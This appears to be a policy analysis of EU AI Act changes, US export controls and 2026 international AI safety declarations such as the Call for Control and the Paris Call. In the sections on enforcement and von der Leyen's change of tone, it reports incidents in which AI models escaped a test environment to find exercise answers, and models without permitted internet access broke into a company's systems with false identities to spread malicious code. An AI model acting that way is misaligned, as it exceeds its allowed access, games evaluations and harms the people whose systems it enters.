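The code of practice came out in July 2025, about two months late. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attribute the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. In March, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act already feared that the Commission would dilute the rules under that pressure, according to Fortune (2025). The finished code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security.

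Kroet (2025) counted 26 first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation, though it later signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content. In May, an AI Office official had told Euronews (2025) that the new administration had not changed American companies' attitude to the code. The signatures support this, since most of the big American developers accepted a code that their government had asked the EU not to adopt.

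On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. It was part of a larger package that also covered data and privacy law, but Parliament and the member states separated the AI part and hurried it through before the high-risk duties were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and signed the law on 8 July.

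| Duty | Start under the 2024 Act | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III areas (hiring, credit, policing) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards were ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards were ready, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
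| Marking of AI content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |

Parliament and the member states undid some of the Commission's proposals. Providers who decide that their system in a sensitive area is not high-risk must still register it, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, although the Commission had wanted to drop that duty. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps a weaker duty: companies must take measures to support such knowledge but need not guarantee any level of it. The same law added the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real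 people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

Machinery got the largest exemption. Makers of AI-equipped machines will follow the EU's machinery regulation instead of most of the AI Act, although the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into that regulation by August 2028.

Alongside the delays, the European Union gave the AI Office more power. With some exceptions, the office now has sole charge of AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission also gained powers over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Most of the affected companies are American, so this part of the omnibus went against what the US government wanted.

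### Enforcement in late 2026

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found its approach very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected developers to have checked whether their models carried systemic risk, drafted the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to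 comply. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Apparently the office had not yet taken those steps. The signatories also warned that the strictest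 duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims. A unit of 36 people will struggle to check them for every major developer.

### Did Brussels give in to Washington?

It is reasonable to suspect that American pressure influenced the Commission's proposal to pause the high-risk rules. The US government asked for a pause in April 2025, and the Commission made its proposal in November. That month, the Financial Times reported that the EU had been discussing adjustments to the Act with the Trump administration. The EU was also worried about tariffs.

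But the push for lighter rules began before Trump's second term. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a September 2024 report for the Commission that excessive regulation was holding European companies back. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The official reason was that technical standards were late. The Act states high-risk duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies rely on standards to learn what is enough. Without them, a firm would have had to guess and bear the consequences if it was wrong. This explains well why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but did not delay those for general-purpose models, whose developers already had the code of practice to follow. It does not explain the exemption for machinery or the weaker duty to train staff, since the missing standards did not require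 either change.

European lobbying explains more of that. On 3 July 2025, 46 chief executives who called themselves "AI Champions" asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. They came from the alliance that had promised €150 billion for AI in Europe at the Paris summit. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, records that governments also pushed for change. The Polish presidency of the Council made simpler digital rules a priority in June 2025, and in October the EU's national leaders called for "ambitious" simplification.

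France had been pushing for lighter rules for two years. In November 2023, during negotiations on the original Act, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models behind chatbots, partly out of concern for Mistral. At a meeting in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany jointly called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. Macron warned at the same meeting that Europe must not become a "vassal" in the digital rivalry between the United States and China. He evidently considered a lighter law compatible with independence from Washington.

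The contents of the omnibus also fit European wishes better than American ones. The US Mission's letter had focused on general-purpose models, and the EU kept the rules for those models on schedule. Business groups had asked for AI to be regulated through product-safety laws in sectors that have their own, and the machinery makers got this. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include large American technology companies, got the fixed dates it wanted for high-risk systems. It also asked for a twelve-month delay to the rules on marking AI content, six months more than the Commission had proposed, but the final law allows four.

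MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, reached the same view soon after the proposal. They pointed out that the Commission had left the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act untouched, although these were Washington's most likely targets. They also noted that it had fined Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025. This shows that the Commission was willing to anger Washington. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because a government can defend the law it values most and still concede part of another.

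European motives are probably enough to explain the delay, with American pressure making it easier for those who already wanted one. Records of the trade talks would be the best check. If American negotiators offered something in return for the delay, or if the Commission's drafts changed after meetings with them, the case for American pressure would be much stronger. December 2027 will be another test, because a second postponement with the standards finished would suggest that late standards were never the main reason. If the US government loses interest in the Act and the EU keeps softening it, the motive is almost certainly European.

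### The American controls of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme that gives the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. American officials had long complained that European law was discriminatory. The Commission now warned that the US controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

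Washington took two models off the market for nearly three weeks, which weakens the argument that governments should not intervene with the most capable models for now. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company can release a model without prior approval, and the AI Office has to follow a legal procedure before it can restrict one.

A defender of the administration could answer that this was a national security measure against a couple of models, while the Act places permanent duties on thousands of companies, including makers of hiring software. This answer is good for the high-risk rules but weak for the systemic risk rules, which also apply to few developers and address some of the same dangers.

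Washington had not settled on government control either. In September Trump announced a pact under which AI companies police themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). But after June it is much harder for an American official to maintain that no government should have a say over American products. The official can still object to the cost of the European rules, or to a foreign regulator having that say.

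## International agreements sought without the United States

The AI Act binds an American developer only if it offers its models in Europe. To influence models that companies keep to themselves or sell elsewhere, European governments needed agreements with other states or with the companies. They made several attempts in 2026, most of them in the eight weeks after mid-September. France led some, and Norway, which is outside the EU, launched the most ambitious one with Finland.

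### New Delhi and Evian

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in New Delhi in February 2026. Macron denied that Europe cared only about regulation and called it a safe place for innovation and investment. He said protecting children from AI and digital abuse would be a priority of France's G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

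The United States nevertheless endorsed the closing declaration, as did China and more than 80 countries in all. The declaration was voluntary and set no limits on any system. Apparently the administration was willing to sign a joint statement on AI if it did not move towards shared rules. The French safety group CeSIA was unimpressed by this kind of text. The title of its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") seems to play on the seven themes, called chakras, into which the organisers had divided the summit's work.

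France then held an AI meeting at its G7 summit in Evian in June. When France later listed the earlier work that its own declaration built on, it cited the "Frontier Safety Commitments" from Seoul but only a "meeting" from Evian, so the Evian meeting probably produced little.

Later that month Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, unveiled an American declaration, the "Declaration on AI Opportunity", at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He also criticised "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should control every layer of its technology, and said he preferred "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs.

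Helberg had a point, since no European country could rebuild the whole chip industry at home. But a country that contributes to breakthroughs can still lose access to a product it depends on. When he spoke on 25 June, American export controls were still keeping Anthropic's two best models off the market.

The White House explains the strategy behind the US turn away from multilateral governance on its page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, which says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". If the US government expects its companies to set the standards, it has little reason to negotiate over them. The strategy resembles the Brussels effect, except that the United States relies on its suppliers rather than, as Europe does, on its customers.

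### Von der Leyen's change of tone

Accidents in July 2026 gave the Europeans a new argument. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, described them in Le Grand Continent's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to an exercise they had been set. In a second group of incidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude that were not supposed to have internet access entered a company's systems without permission and created false identities to try to spread malicious code.

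On 16 September, Commission president von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She also promised closer work on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In Paris in February 2025, she had promised to cut red tape and had defended safety rules mainly because they build trust and are good for business, but in the September address she treated the speed of development as a problem in itself.

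It is unclear how much she was asking for. The German edition of Euronews reported that she demanded a brake on frontier models, while the French edition used *encadrer* (to regulate or set a framework). Either way, the EU could do little about the pace of development by itself, since its powers extend only to its own market.

Her new position is consistent with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which she had supported, because the omnibus did not delay the rules for the most capable models.

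### The Call for Control

Five days later Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York, where leaders were gathering for the UN General Assembly. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
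2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution to set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The third request goes furthest. Under the proposal, a model crossing a capability threshold would trigger a meeting of states, though not necessarily a halt. Such a threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The first request is vaguer than it looks, because the signatories address it to companies and do not say who would make the testing mandatory. In the EU, the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them.

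The first list of signatories included leaders or ministers from 20 countries, along with von der Leyen for the Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates signed, but only eight of the EU's 27 members did. A day later the list had grown to 21 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. The signatories were therefore asking mostly for duties on other countries' companies, so they could easily sign the request but would struggle to carry it out.

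France's absence was the most surprising, because Macron had often called for international rules. On 23 September, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented, and cautioned that not signing was different from opposing the text. Reports some days later counted France as a signatory, but the government does not appear to have explained the delay.

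Timing and prestige are the more plausible reasons, since France was about to host its own meeting on the same subject. France may also have disliked the word "mandatory", because mandatory rules would apply to Mistral as well as to OpenAI. The declaration France produced in November does not include mandatory testing, although France also needed companies to sign it. Disagreement over a new international institution is an unlikely reason, because Barrot himself called for a global mechanism to govern AI two days after the launch.

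### The Security Council meeting

France held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to call a meeting on AI on the 23rd. Barrot summoned Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and invited Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also spoke.

The company heads asked to be regulated. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Amodei wanted countries to set common standards for testing, work out how to verify what a model can do, and agree that AI must not build biological weapons. Barrot compared the situation to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Nineteen months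 earlier, the organisers of Macron's summit had dismissed such comparisons as science fiction.

Kratsios refused on behalf of the United States. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", and he offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. An American sceptic could add Vance's earlier point that market leaders like rules because rules burden newcomers. That suspicion fits OpenAI and Anthropic reasonably well, but less so Hugging Face, whose business depends on many small developers sharing models.

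The other permanent members were divided too. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) record that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that people could fully enjoy AI's benefits only once it was properly regulated. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

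The United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding resolution, so the meeting could do little more than record countries' positions. Barrot later made the optimistic claim that it was the first step in an effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the AP that the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

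### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron tried a different method by asking governments and companies to sign the same voluntary declaration. He brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, at the Élysée and by video, and the Élysée published the declaration that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories made six main promises, most of them qualified.

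| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | All signatories will establish a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | It will build on existing frameworks |
| Published findings | All will publish results in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Independent testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
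| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers will build ways to halt a model, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Incident alerts | All will share information and work on early warning | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments will offer secure and confidential ways to report systemic risks | Whistleblowers need "reasonable grounds" |

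The shutdown promise is the firmest. It covers unreleased models, which matters because the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. It cannot cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developers acknowledge the related danger of abliteration, or editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they promise nothing specific about it.

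For common evaluation, the signatories point to an existing international network for measuring advanced AI. It grew out of a group of government AI safety institutes that the United States helped found in 2024, so American experts could contribute to the methods without their government signing anything.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise. In France, these include the AI Act's binding duties. For an American company operating at home, they are whatever the US federal government requires, and in late 2026 it required very little by law.

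In the heading on incidents, the signatories commit to early warning systems, but in the text below they only "recognize the value" of better reporting. They set no deadline for reporting an accident and name no office to receive the report.

The whistleblower promise is more concrete, but most of the people who could use it work in the United States. A French or Canadian official could listen to an engineer from San Francisco but could do little if her company fired her. British employees may gain more, including those at Google DeepMind in London, although Google did not sign.

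Governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, although the Commission had dropped its own liability proposal the year before.

### Who signed

The lists of signatories differ by date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories. By 10 November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch list includes Japan's government, which the Canadian list does not, but omits the Japanese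 company Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

Neither the Commission nor Germany is on any of these lists, although both had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. Only three EU members signed the Paris Call, so it is hard to call this a European position. Britain, by contrast, had joined the United States in refusing the Paris statement of 2025, but signed Macron's text in 2026 without Washington.

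Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Google's absence weakens the agreement most, because the company makes some of the most capable models in the world.

### Are voluntary promises worth having?

CeSIA objected that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power and contained no shared risk limits. Such a limit would prohibit all developers from doing a specific thing or set a level of danger at which they must all stop. Without one, a company can build the shutdown mechanism it promised and still decide for itself when to use it.

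CeSIA had previously argued that companies and governments tend to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted an equivalent for AI of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. CeSIA acknowledged that reactors and data centres differ, but thought some of the verification methods could carry over. It also helped launch the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, a call for international "red lines" on AI with more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners.

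France's own reasoning supports CeSIA here. Barrot wrote that he had taken AI to the Security Council because OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered serious accidents despite promising to make their models more secure. Less than seven weeks after that meeting, France accepted new promises from the same two companies. The Seoul promises of 2024 are another warning, since the French organisers left no slot at their own summit for following them up.

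The case for the Paris Call is that most leading AI developers are American, their government opposes global rules, and a treaty without the United States would not bind them. A declaration that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft will sign at least reaches some of the people who make the decisions, and journalists and employees can hold them to it.

Voluntary practices can also become law. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. More companies took up the practice through the Seoul promises, and the EU's code of practice later included such frameworks in its guidance on the AI Act. Companies can start comparing test methods immediately, whereas negotiating red lines would take years.

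This defence holds for the signatories, but it depends on someone checking. The French and Dutch copies of the declaration list "verification" among the urgent matters, but the Canadian copy omits the word, and none of the three contains a procedure for it. CeSIA's prediction will look too pessimistic if the first standardised results appear in 2027 and include some that embarrass the companies, but it will look right if nobody publishes any results.

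### Washington's alternative

The Trump administration preferred arrangements it could control. It talked to China and had a domestic Accord on Super Intelligence with six leading developers. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the companies might set up their own body for safety and security standards under the accord.

In the summer, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the US and China as moving apart. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, however, Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After the visit, the US announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But in the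 same week Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted with Xi's.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the Chinese account, AI was to stay "always under human control", wording close to that of the Call for Control, which neither country had signed. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

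On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). So he accepted that AI was dangerous enough to discuss with a rival, but rejected the kind of rules European leaders wanted.

There is a reasonable argument for dealing with Beijing first, because American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest models. A limit that both governments enforced would cover far more of the danger than a declaration by nine governments. It could also ease each side's fear that caution would give the other the lead, a fear that was one of Trump's main objections to rules.

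But by early December the two governments had not published any such limit. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing also helps third countries only if someone passes the warning on, which matters to France because the break-in that alarmed it hit a company with French roots.

Britain hopes to bring the two approaches together. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Miliband told the Security Council that his government would put AI at the centre of the discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States would have to agree to any such standards.
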